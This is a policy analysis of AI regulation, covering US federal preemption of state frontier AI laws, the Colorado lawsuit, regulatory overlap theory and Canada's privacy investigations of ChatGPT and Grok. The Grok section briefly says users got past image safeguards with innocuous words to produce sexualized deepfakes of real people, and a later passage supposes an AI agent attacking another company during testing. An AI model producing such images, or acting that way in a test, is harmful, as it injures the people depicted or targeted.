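In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems that help make decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. It required developers and the companies using these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats people based on traits such as race or sex. In April 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to block it.

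The federal government joined the case on April 24. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because companies would have to consider people's race or sex to avoid unequal results, while systems designed to increase diversity were exempt.

This choice was surprising because the executive order had named interstate commerce as a ground the task force could use. Courts can strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses elsewhere or burdens trade between states too heavily. But the Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. An AI law that treats local and outside companies alike would be difficult to defeat on this ground.

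An equal protection claim avoids that problem but applies to fewer laws. California's frontier law requires developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents. It does not classify people by race or sex, so the Colorado argument would be of little use against it.

Colorado agreed to pause enforcement while the case was open, then replaced the law in May 2026. The new version, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the general duty of care and relies more on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable results and letting them ask for a human review. The replacement made a ruling on the old law unnecessary, so the case set no precedent.

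Colorado lawmakers had been trying to rewrite the law since 2024 and had already postponed it once, so the federal government was not the only cause of the change. The lawsuit probably made them act faster.

### The June draft: broad and temporary

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal duties for frontier developers and blocked certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

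The draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does before deploying a model, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model meets safety thresholds for release. In *Congress Should Do Something*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, Bullock (2026) noted that "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, so there is no precedent to show how judges would read it.

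The three state frontier laws were the draft's obvious targets, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all of them. Roll Call adds California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, and it covers a question that took up much of the Canadian privacy commissioners' ChatGPT investigation.

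Bullock considered the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI so far but thought its preemption clause made it harmful overall. He would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with federal rules on the same subjects.

### The FRONTIER Act: narrow and permanent

The sponsors moved towards that position over the next seven weeks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced as H.R. 9925 in July, covers only the frontier part of the June draft. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

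Section 9(b) contains the preemption clause. No state or local government could "adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

- what a developer must disclose about catastrophic risks;
- audits and other outside checks of how it manages those risks;
- reports to government about safety or security incidents.

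The word "new" is ambiguous, so a state could argue that the clause bars only later laws. But the clause also covers enforcement, which suggests that it reaches existing laws too. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the sponsors clearly meant to include them. Courts give such summaries less weight than the text, so Congress would do better to name the three laws in the bill.

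The bill protects four kinds of state law. States could still:

- enforce general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, including through privacy, consumer and civil rights law;
- protect minors from harm caused by AI;
- set rules for their own agencies' purchase and use of AI.

The multistate investigation of OpenAI could therefore continue, since it appears to rest largely on general consumer law. Most of Colorado's replacement law would probably survive because it concerns decisions about people, and so would California's AB 2013 because its disclosures are not about catastrophic risk. Illinois's audit requirement, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and California's requirement to publish safety frameworks would all be preempted.

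#### Where the clause reaches further than the federal duties

The federal duties and the ban on state duties do not cover the same companies. A developer whose largest model used less than 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill, but the part of the ban that covers incident reporting applies to safety incidents involving any "AI model", regardless of size.

If a small company's therapy chatbot for adults gives a patient dangerous advice, a state might want the developer to report such cases to its health department. The FRONTIER Act would not require a report, because the model is too small, and could stop the state from requiring one. The exception for laws on the use of AI might not help, because it does not allow states to impose duties on developers over training, evaluation or release. The state could probably still require a clinic using the chatbot to report.

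In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, raises a similar worry about laws that protect patients and consumers. Limiting the clause to developers with a matching federal duty would remove most of the problem.

Another mismatch could grow because the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the federal duties to cover those models.

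#### What state attorneys general would get

State attorneys general could opt in to the federal system. They would then receive the incident reports that developers send to the Under Secretary, along with the developers' confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally. California and New York officials could share information about the same incident, though it is unclear whether their own laws allow this.

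An attorney general who had opted in could also sue for a court order or a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

But the US Attorney General could take control of almost any case. If the federal government sued first, no state could sue the same developer over the same violations while that case was open. If a state sued first and the federal government followed, the overlapping parts of the state's case would be paused. They would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

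Facebook's 2019 federal settlement over Cambridge Analytica left the states free to bring their own cases, and they did. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a low federal settlement would probably end every state's claim over the same frontier violation.

### Where the proposals stand

The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative record saved in September, shows no later action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a full House vote.

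On November 19, two Democrats and a Republican outlined a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, but Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
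|---|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Those that specifically regulate model development | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | None that are stricter than the federal rules |
| How long | Three years | No expiry date | Not applicable |
| Stage | Discussion draft, June 2026 | In committee since July 2026 | Outline, November 2026 |

Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. A Democratic Congress may well prefer the SAFE AI approach, which is closer to what 26 attorneys general, most of them Democrats, requested in September. The president would still have to sign any such bill, and his March framework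 asked for preemption.

### The case for one national rule

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that developers need a single standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) contains no estimate of the patchwork's cost.

The best-known estimate of the cost of differing state laws concerns privacy. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. The total covers the compliance work and lost productivity that each law would cause for businesses in other states. Only twenty states have a comprehensive privacy law even now. The estimate is also a poor guide to frontier AI, because privacy laws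 apply to a vast number of businesses and frontier AI laws to only a handful.

Will Rinehart, a policy researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, produced a closer estimate in 2025. He asked several AI models to read an early version of New York's frontier bill as a compliance officer would and estimate the work involved. The estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $560,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company that just meets New York's $500 million threshold.

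The method is crude, since nobody had real compliance records to check the answers against. The figure also would not include the cost of delaying a release. But it would have to be too low by a very large factor before these costs became a serious burden for a company such as OpenAI.

Complying with three state frontier laws should also cost a developer much less than three times what it costs to comply with one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them all as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a developer can reuse most of its paperwork. The expensive patchwork is the privacy laws and the rules on automated decisions that apply to thousands of ordinary businesses. The FRONTIER Act would leave almost all of these in place. Its savings would come mainly from preventing more states from writing very different frontier laws.

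Federal expertise is a better argument for displacing state laws than cost. Bullock notes that Illinois's law tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards but gives no state agency explicit power to set them. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors may compete by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and withdraw licences. Bullock also notes that xAI meets California's law with a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

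National security is another reason for federal control. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. Bullock thought the episode showed the need for a proper legal process. The FRONTIER Act would provide one by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, subject to time limits, a hearing and court review. Such a power would probably not work if each of the fifty states held it.

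Both arguments support creating federal rules, but Congress could do that without removing state ones, as in the SAFE AI outline. The reason for preemption is partly political. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support it, and Trahan accepted it in return for federal duties. Without preemption, some Republicans and companies would have less reason to back those duties.

### The case for state authority

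States have acted while Congress has not. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as laboratories that have tried several approaches to AI. The most demanding bills failed, and the ones that became law were modest and resembled what companies already did. New York rewrote its law within months, and Colorado replaced its own within two years. A supporter of preemption could argue that the states have finished experimenting and Congress can now copy the result, but Congress would probably take much longer than those states did to repair a mistake in a permanent national law.

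Many critics also feared that a federal law would be weaker than what it replaced. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported one complaint that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". This objection is somewhat less convincing now, because the FRONTIER Act would require more than any of the three state laws. It adds minimum federal standards for safety frameworks, emergency orders, and continuing checks by licensed verifiers for the largest developers.

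The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause. It now supports the FRONTIER Act, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

How well a federal ceiling works depends on the officials who enforce it. The FRONTIER Act would put the Department of Commerce in charge, and Bullock observed that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. State attorneys general could sue over violations, but they would be enforcing federal requirements. If the department set weak standards for safety frameworks, states could not strengthen them.

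The FRONTIER Act's lack of an expiry date makes this worse. The Act would shut states out until Congress changed the law, whereas the June draft would have restored their powers after three years unless Congress acted. A narrow clause with an expiry date would combine the better features of the two bills.

### The gap before the federal rules begin

ARI's most practical objection is that the FRONTIER Act's ban on state duties would start as soon as the act became law, whereas the federal market for independent verification could take years to develop. The bill's text only partly supports this objection, because it also requires a simpler annual audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, and that audit would come sooner.

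If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the dates for an existing large developer would be:

| Duty | Under state law on that date | Federal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | In force | March 1, 2027 |
| Incident reporting | In force | Starts when the government opens a reporting channel, due by August 28, 2027 |
| Published safety framework | In force | March 1, 2028 |
| Annual compliance audit | Due to start in Illinois in 2028 | March 1, 2028 |
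| Continuing checks by a licensed verifier | Not required | One year after the first suitable verifier gets a licence |

Ordinary audits would start nationally only a little later than in Illinois. The licensed checks have no fixed start date, but no state requires them now, so delaying them would not remove an existing protection. The serious gap is in the duties that states already enforce. For up to six months, a developer that lost control of a model might have no duty under a frontier law to report it to anyone, unless the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For up to a year, developers would not have to publish or follow a safety framework.

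As written, the FRONTIER Act would remove working state rules before replacing them. Congress could fix this with one sentence delaying each part of the ban until the matching federal duty takes effect. With that change, an expiry date, and a preemption clause limited to developers that have federal duties, the case for preempting the three state laws would be fairly strong.

The White House's interim arrangement is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

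The reported terms give states no role. State officials do not choose the auditors and are not entitled to see the results. The accord also does not displace any state law, because a company's promise to the president is not federal law.

States may still have some influence through their consumer laws. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls, a state attorney general could sue it for deception, as states have done for years over privacy promises.

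## Does overlap leave gaps or let companies choose their regulator?

Scholars of public administration have argued since the 1960s that overlapping regulators can protect the public, because one may catch what another misses. Supporters of preemption treat overlap mainly as a cost to companies. Whether overlap protects the public depends on how the regulators behave and on whether a company can steer its case to the one it prefers.

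### Overlap as insurance

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in a 1969 article, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". He described an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could use other parts of the plane to compensate. Landau credited the airliner's reliability to its being "a very redundant system", meaning one with more parts than it strictly needs.

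Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's result that each spare part costs about the same as the last but cuts the risk of failure by a multiple. Another political scientist, Jonathan Bendor, illustrated the point with car brakes in an example reproduced on fs.blog. If one brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand. Landau also warned that an organization with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, according to Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021).

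The ChatGPT case gives this argument some support. The federal and Alberta offices found a breach of accuracy requirements, but Quebec's Commission did not, and only Quebec's law covered ChatGPT's default training setting. An investigation under only one of the four laws would have missed at least one of these problems.

But Bendor's arithmetic works only if the circuits fail independently, and a joint investigation loses part of that independence. OpenAI refused all four offices access to its systems, which left them with the company's own tests of its privacy filter. If those tests were misleading, every office that relied on them would make the same mistake. The offices made four separate legal judgments, but on one set of facts. Pooling the evidence saved them and OpenAI a lot of duplicated work, but it also removed some of the protection against error that duplication provides.

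The simplest objection to overlap is that it duplicates costs, though the cost of complying with several state laws looks small for frontier developers. Free riding is a more serious problem. If each regulator expects another to check, they may all check less. Adding backups can then make a system less reliable, according to the theoretical paper *Redundancy and Reliability*.

Suppose a single regulator would catch 90% of serious faults in chatbots. If four regulators share the job and each relaxes until it catches only 40%, the chance that all four miss a fault is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%, compared with 10% for the single regulator. The four do better only if each catches more than about 44%. The law professor William Buzbee argued in 2003 that overlapping jurisdiction can lead to free riding and too little regulation in practice, according to Biber's *The More the Merrier* (2012).

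Another law professor, Jacob Gersen, was more hopeful about rivalry in a 2006 article on "overlapping and underlapping jurisdiction". Underlap occurs when statutes don't clearly assign a matter to any agency. Gersen argued that a legislature can use overlap to motivate agencies, since an agency that might lose a subject to a rival has a reason to build expertise and act. This assumes that agencies want the subject, but a privacy office with a small budget and a backlog of complaints may prefer to leave a chatbot to another regulator.

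### Coordination without a common boss

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, think "redundancy" is the wrong word, because agencies rarely do exactly the same job. They distinguish four arrangements:

- several agencies have essentially the same function;
- agencies have the same purpose but cover different sectors, products or territories;
- agencies with different missions have to cooperate on some tasks;
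- every agency must agree before something can happen.

Canada's privacy commissioners mostly fit the second arrangement. A German employer's AI system fits the third, because both the Bundesnetzagentur and a data protection authority oversee it.

Freeman and Rossi argue that good coordination can preserve the benefits of overlap, such as insurance against one agency's failure, while reducing its drawbacks. They say a memorandum of understanding suits internal matters, such as sharing staff and information, and works best when the agencies mostly agree. Joint rulemaking, in which agencies write one binding regulation together, suits industry-wide standards. Canada's commissioners have a memorandum but nothing like joint rulemaking, because their common guidance isn't binding.

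The main objection is that sharing a job makes it unclear who is responsible for it. Freeman and Rossi accept that agencies may neglect shared duties and blame one another when a program fails. They reply that coordination makes agencies watch each other, and that a central decision-maker can step in when agencies refuse to cooperate. This reply is weaker in a federation, because they wrote about federal agencies, most of which answer to one president, while nobody can order British Columbia's commissioner to agree with Ottawa's. Among the systems described here, the European Data Protection Board comes closest to being a central decision-maker because it can overrule a national authority.

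### A test for forum shopping

Freeman and Rossi also think companies are most likely to play agencies against one another where one agency can block, dominate or neutralize the others. In some accounts of the 2008 financial crisis, banks did this by approaching sympathetic regulators to counteract a more aggressive one. According to Biber, a group lobbying two agencies to stop something needs to win over only one if that agency has a veto, but must win over both if each can act alone.

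Forum shopping therefore seems to need three conditions:

1. The company controls the fact that decides who regulates it, such as the location of its head office.
2. That regulator's decision binds the others.
3. The regulators differ in strictness, which includes how fast they work and how heavily they penalize.

A company cannot choose its regulator without the first condition. Without the second, it can choose a lenient regulator but still face the strict ones, and without the third, it gains nothing by choosing.

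| System | What decides who regulates | Can the company control it? | Does one decision bind the others? | Do regulators differ in strictness? | Room for forum shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian privacy law | Mainly where the affected people are | Barely | No | Yes | Little |
| GDPR, for companies based in the EU | The company's main establishment | Yes | Yes, unless another authority objects | Yes, in practice | Considerable, but the Board limits it |
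| US state law | Where the affected people are; for lawsuits, partly where the parties choose to sue | Not for regulators, partly for courts | No | Yes | Little among regulators, more among courts |

A company can hardly control where its users live, except by leaving. Clearview AI left Canada in 2020 and still lost in British Columbia's courts. OpenAI instead argued that the federal investigation removed British Columbia's authority, which would have left the federal commissioner's softer result as the only one there. The argument failed before the commissioner, but it shows that a company can also try to create the second condition in court.

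OpenAI changed its regulator under the GDPR by making its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data. The move shows that a company can choose its regulator, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted leniency, because there are ordinary business reasons to join the other American technology companies in Dublin. Objections from other data protection authorities also limit what a company can gain. After such objections, WhatsApp's fine was several times what Ireland had proposed, so the more dependable advantage of a slow lead authority may be delay.

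In the United States, Meta's settlements with the Federal Trade Commission and 48 states did not stop New Mexico from winning its own case. Both sides have more choice when it comes to courts. xAI sued Colorado before the state could enforce its AI law, and state attorneys general can sue at home, in front of local juries. *Personal Jurisdiction and Federalism* (2025), a law review article, suggests that overlapping authority among state courts may bring practical benefits such as experimentation and cooperation.

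The test also helps judge reforms. The German Bundesrat's bill would make one state authority's assessment of an AI system binding on the others, which would create the second condition inside Germany. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar in the United States, because a federal settlement could end the states' claims over the same violations. A developer could not choose who sued it first, but it could settle quickly with a lenient federal government.

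### Four kinds of gap

Some gaps are territorial. Berlin's data protection commissioner could not order DeepSeek to do anything outside Berlin, so she and three other state authorities had to rely on Apple and Google to act nationwide.

Other gaps depend on what the law covers. When xAI's chatbot Grok began producing sexual images of real people in late 2025, Canada appears to have had no federal regulator responsible for the safety of chatbots. The harm reached a federal regulator largely because the images showed identifiable people and so counted as personal information. The government introduced a bill with safety requirements for chatbots on June 10, 2026, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

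A regulator may also have authority over the conduct but no adequate remedy, as the federal commissioner has found with Facebook since 2019. British Columbia's commissioner, who took part in the joint investigation of Facebook, can issue orders but does not appear to have issued any against the company. This is consistent with Buzbee's worry that regulators will leave work to one another, although the office may have had other reasons.

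The last kind of gap is delay. By the time the four offices published their findings about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI had withdrawn both models.

Regulators with different statutes can cover subjects and remedies that the others lack, provided that the one with the right power joins the case. They do much less to close gaps in time if they all work to the same timetable.

### The Grok investigation

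Grok is available in its own app and on X, the social network. On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI introduced a button that let people edit pictures posted on X, including other people's. Users soon found that they could get past the safeguards with innocuous words such as "paint" or "floss" and produce sexualized deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people.

The scale is uncertain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images worldwide between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. X told the federal privacy commissioner that it had removed 126 posts by March 6 after reports from users in Canada. The two figures measure different things, but even allowing for Canada's small share of X's users, people probably reported only a fraction of the images.

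#### Who investigated

The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened the case on January 15, 2026 without waiting for a complaint. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced that it was expanding an investigation of X, begun in February 2025 over another matter, and adding xAI. Its findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp* (2026), came out on June 11. They name no provincial authority as taking part, and the office claimed authority only "within its federal jurisdiction of responsibility".

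The provinces' laws could presumably have applied too, because X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada. Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing overlap with coordination. Grok illustrates the difference, because the four privacy laws overlapped much as they had for ChatGPT, but this time the offices did not run a joint investigation. It is unclear whether any province opened its own case.

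Speed may be the reason. The federal office called the matter pressing and combined its analysis of the two companies to save time. It finished in just under five months, whereas the ChatGPT investigation took 36. But this comparison overstates how much time working alone saves, because the Grok case concerned one narrow practice and the office relied on the companies' written answers and public sources. The ChatGPT team also interviewed employees and tested the models.

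#### What the office found

X and xAI argued that users were responsible for the images they asked for. The office disagreed because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. It found two breaches of PIPEDA:

- **No valid consent.** A sexual deepfake is sensitive personal information even though what it shows is false, so the companies needed the express consent of the person depicted. They had no process for obtaining it.
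- **An inappropriate purpose.** The companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image tool, but not one that allowed non-consensual sexual images. They could have built in stronger safeguards before launch at a comparable cost.

The companies' own risk assessments were weak. xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexual deepfakes as a "low" risk and had not separately assessed Grok's public account on X, where most of the problems occurred. X did not update its assessment to cover the newer image model until March 2026.

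#### What the office could order

The office could not issue orders. It recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked, and they refused. "I can't force them to do it," Dufresne said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). The companies did agree to quarterly reports, annual outside audits and regular monitoring for new deepfakes. The office still declared the complaint well-founded and not resolved, because the companies had not shown that their safeguards were effective.

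If one of the three provincial authorities with order-making power had joined and found a breach, it could have ordered the companies to suspend the tool for people in that province. The federal office seems to have gained speed by working alone but lost the help of the only Canadian privacy regulators with stronger powers. A federal investigation followed by quick provincial orders based on the same evidence might have provided both speed and those powers.

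The Canadian investigation also came too late to explain the most important early changes. xAI blocked many of the prompts on Grok's public account on January 8 and extended the block to its other services on January 14, the day before Dufresne opened the case. X later reported that these and other measures had cut violations by about half, but gave no baseline. Other regulators were already looking at Grok when Canada opened its case, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Faces Probe by Canada Over Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026). Pressure from abroad or bad publicity probably did more than Canadian law to bring about the early changes.

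In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026), Dufresne said the safeguards should have been in place from the start and again asked for the power to issue orders and penalties. The government introduced Bill C-36 four days later, but the bill would not close the remedy gap until about 2030 if law professor Michael Geist's estimate, cited by Parliament Audit, is right.

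### Does the strictest regulator set the rule for everyone?

Overlap also raises the opposite worry, that one province could in effect govern the whole country. If a company finds it cheaper to run one product everywhere, it may follow the strictest regulator's rule everywhere. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the state's car emission standards. Four of the Canadian cases allow a rough check of whether this happens.

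| Company | Strictest demand | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Quebec: the most protective privacy settings by default | Offered all Canadian users a settings check-up, which does not itself change the defaults |
| OpenAI | British Columbia and Alberta: valid consent for scraped data; Quebec: training on conversations only if users opt in | Promised clearer notices and other measures, but neither of these |
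| Clearview AI | All four offices: stop collecting the faces of people in Canada and delete those it had | Left the Canadian market but refused to do either |
| X and xAI | Federal office: suspend the image tool | Kept the tool and tightened safeguards for all users |

None of the four companies accepted the strictest demand. TikTok and OpenAI adopted milder measures and mostly applied them nationwide. Once a company has built a notice, a settings page or a filter, offering it to everyone costs little. Companies resisted when a rule threatened the data or the product their business depended on.

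Four cases are a small sample, and they probably understate the effect. Regulators investigate companies that have not complied, so a company that quietly adopted Quebec's rule across Canada would not appear in the table. State legislation offers some further evidence against the worry, however, because New York rewrote its frontier AI law to resemble California's milder one.

The worry is most realistic for rules about training. A company can show Quebec users a different settings page, but training a separate model for British Columbia would be very expensive. If the province enforced its consent rule against scraped data, OpenAI would have to change how it trains its models for everyone, find a way to exclude people in British Columbia from the data, or stop serving the province. Clearview agreed to take steps to exclude Illinois residents, so exclusion may be possible in some cases, but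 OpenAI has said it cannot identify the people in its raw data. British Columbia's commissioner has not yet forced OpenAI to choose.

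## Could coordinated regulators oversee frontier AI?

The worst dangers of a frontier model, such as a cyberattack or help in making a weapon, may involve no personal information and may appear before the developer has released anything. To deal with them, a regulator would need:

1. authority over harms that involve no personal data;
2. access to models before release, and while the developer uses them internally;
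3. staff who can test what a model is able to do;
4. a secure way to hold secrets, such as attack methods that a test has uncovered;
5. the ability to respond within days;
6. the power to halt a model.

### How the joint privacy investigations measure up

| Need | Evidence from Canada's joint investigations | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority beyond personal data | The four statutes cover only personal information | No |
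| Access before release and during internal use | The offices examined versions of ChatGPT already on the market, and OpenAI refused access to its systems | No |
| Technical staff | The federal laboratory tested two models over about six months, through ordinary user accounts | Partly |
| Handling of secrets | Written agreements let the offices share confidential files | Partly |
| Response within days | The fastest joint case took about a year, and ChatGPT took three | No |
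| Power to halt | Three provinces can order a company to stop inside their borders, while the federal office can only recommend it | Partly |

Pooling technical staff is the part of the method that would transfer best, because one federal laboratory served all four offices. But testing whether a model can break into a computer network takes different skills from acting as an ordinary user. People who can do this testing are scarce and AI companies pay them very well, so ten provinces or fifty states hiring separately would mostly compete with one another.

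Regulators would find it harder to share secrets than staff. Confidentiality agreements suit company records, but a file on how a model defeated a security system would be useful to criminals, and each office that holds a copy is another place they could steal it from. California's *SB 53* addresses the legal part of the problem by exempting incident reports, and developers' confidential summaries of risks from internal use of their models, from the state's public-records law.

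Authority, access and the power to halt all depend on statutes, and a legislature could grant them to a group of regulators as easily as to one. Coordination caused only some of the delay, since the federal office took nearly five months over Grok on its own. Privacy offices investigate before they act, but a frontier regulator would often have to impose a temporary halt in the first days and make its findings later. As an indication of the pace, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

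### Who could legislate in Canada?

The provinces could pass frontier AI laws under their power over property and civil rights. British Columbia, for example, could copy California and require any developer with customers in the province to publish a safety framework. It would have more trouble regulating tests in a foreign data centre, although the Clearview ruling shows that provincial law can reach companies with no office or customers in the province.

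One of three powers that Canada's Parliament could try to use is its power over trade and commerce. This power covers trade across borders, and also trade in general if a law passes five tests that the Supreme Court set out in *General Motors v. City National Leasing* (1989). One test requires the law to deal with trade as a whole instead of a single industry, which may be hard for a statute aimed at a handful of AI developers to pass. Another requires that the provinces be constitutionally unable to pass such a law themselves. The Court rejected a national securities regulator on these grounds in 2011, because the proposed law would have governed everyday dealings that provinces already regulated. In 2018 it accepted a narrower plan in which Parliament dealt only with risks to the whole financial system. An AI law that covered only catastrophic risks would resemble the 2018 plan.

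Canada's Parliament can use its criminal law power to prohibit something dangerous and attach a penalty. The Supreme Court upheld gun licensing on this basis in 2000, so a licence requirement for the most dangerous AI models is plausible. But in 2010 it struck down parts of a federal law on assisted reproduction because they mostly regulated medical practice, a provincial matter.

Parliament's residual power to make laws for the "peace, order, and good government" of Canada covers subjects the constitution does not give to the provinces, including some matters of national concern. In 2021 the Court relied on it to uphold a national minimum price on carbon emissions, partly because one province's failure to act could harm the others. The same argument applies to a model that can attack computers anywhere. The Court relies on this power sparingly because each use permanently enlarges Parliament's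 role.

No court has ruled on a federal AI law. A narrow statute on catastrophic risk would probably be upheld on at least one of these grounds, while a general one covering hiring, housing and medical care would be more vulnerable to a provincial challenge.

#### The federal bill that failed

The government first tried a general law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was part of Bill C-27 in 2022. It relied mainly on the trade power and covered "high-impact" systems that companies designed or offered in interprovincial or international trade. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks and tell a federal minister about material harm. If a system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the company to stop using it or offering it.

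Critics objected that the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations and that the new AI and Data Commissioner would be an official in the department that promotes the AI industry. Teresa Scassa, the law professor who linked the Clearview decision to OpenAI, was among those who wanted a more independent regulator. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose models, but the bill was still in committee when it lapsed.

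#### What Canada has now

The government opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with a budget of $50 million over five years. The institute funds and carries out research on the risks of advanced AI, works with similar institutes abroad, and can test models that developers agree to share. It has no statutory power to demand models or documents, or to give companies orders.

The institute has some of the expertise that privacy commissioners lack but does not have their legal powers, so a partnership looks sensible. However, the clause in PIPEDA that lets the federal commissioner share files with provincial counterparts does not mention a research institute. Parliament would probably have to add the institute to that clause before it and the commissioners could work together on a company's confidential evidence.

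The government's main AI bill of 2026, Bill C-34, concerns chatbots. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, reports that it would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind them. The bill includes measures against harmful content and protocols for users at risk of suicide or violence, according to Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, an advocacy group, told Ridder that the bill's effect depends heavily on details not yet settled. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wants stronger rules on chatbots that flatter their users.

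Neither Bill C-34 nor the privacy bill, C-36, seems to address an AI agent that attacks another company during a developer's internal test. No province appears to have proposed a frontier AI law like California's. Ontario's 2024 AI statute concerns the public sector.

### Five ways to share the job

#### Joint teams under separate laws

Regulators could oversee frontier AI the way Canada's privacy commissioners work together now, with each applying its own law and contributing to one team. This needs no constitutional change, and if one office becomes unwilling to act or loses its funding, the others can continue. It might work better among California, New York and Illinois than it has in Canada, because their frontier laws are more alike than the four Canadian privacy laws.

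The main objection to having coordinated regulators oversee frontier AI is that no single regulator is in charge. Regulators can publish different conclusions about a chatbot three years after the fact without much harm, but a developer who must decide within hours whether to shut down a model needs one answer.

#### A lead authority

One regulator could lead each case on behalf of the others, as in the EU. In the United States, California is the obvious candidate because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a note on SB 53 by the law firm Latham & Watkins, already describes the state this way, though no other state has agreed to follow California's decisions. A lead regulator could build one strong technical team, and developers would share their secrets with only one office.

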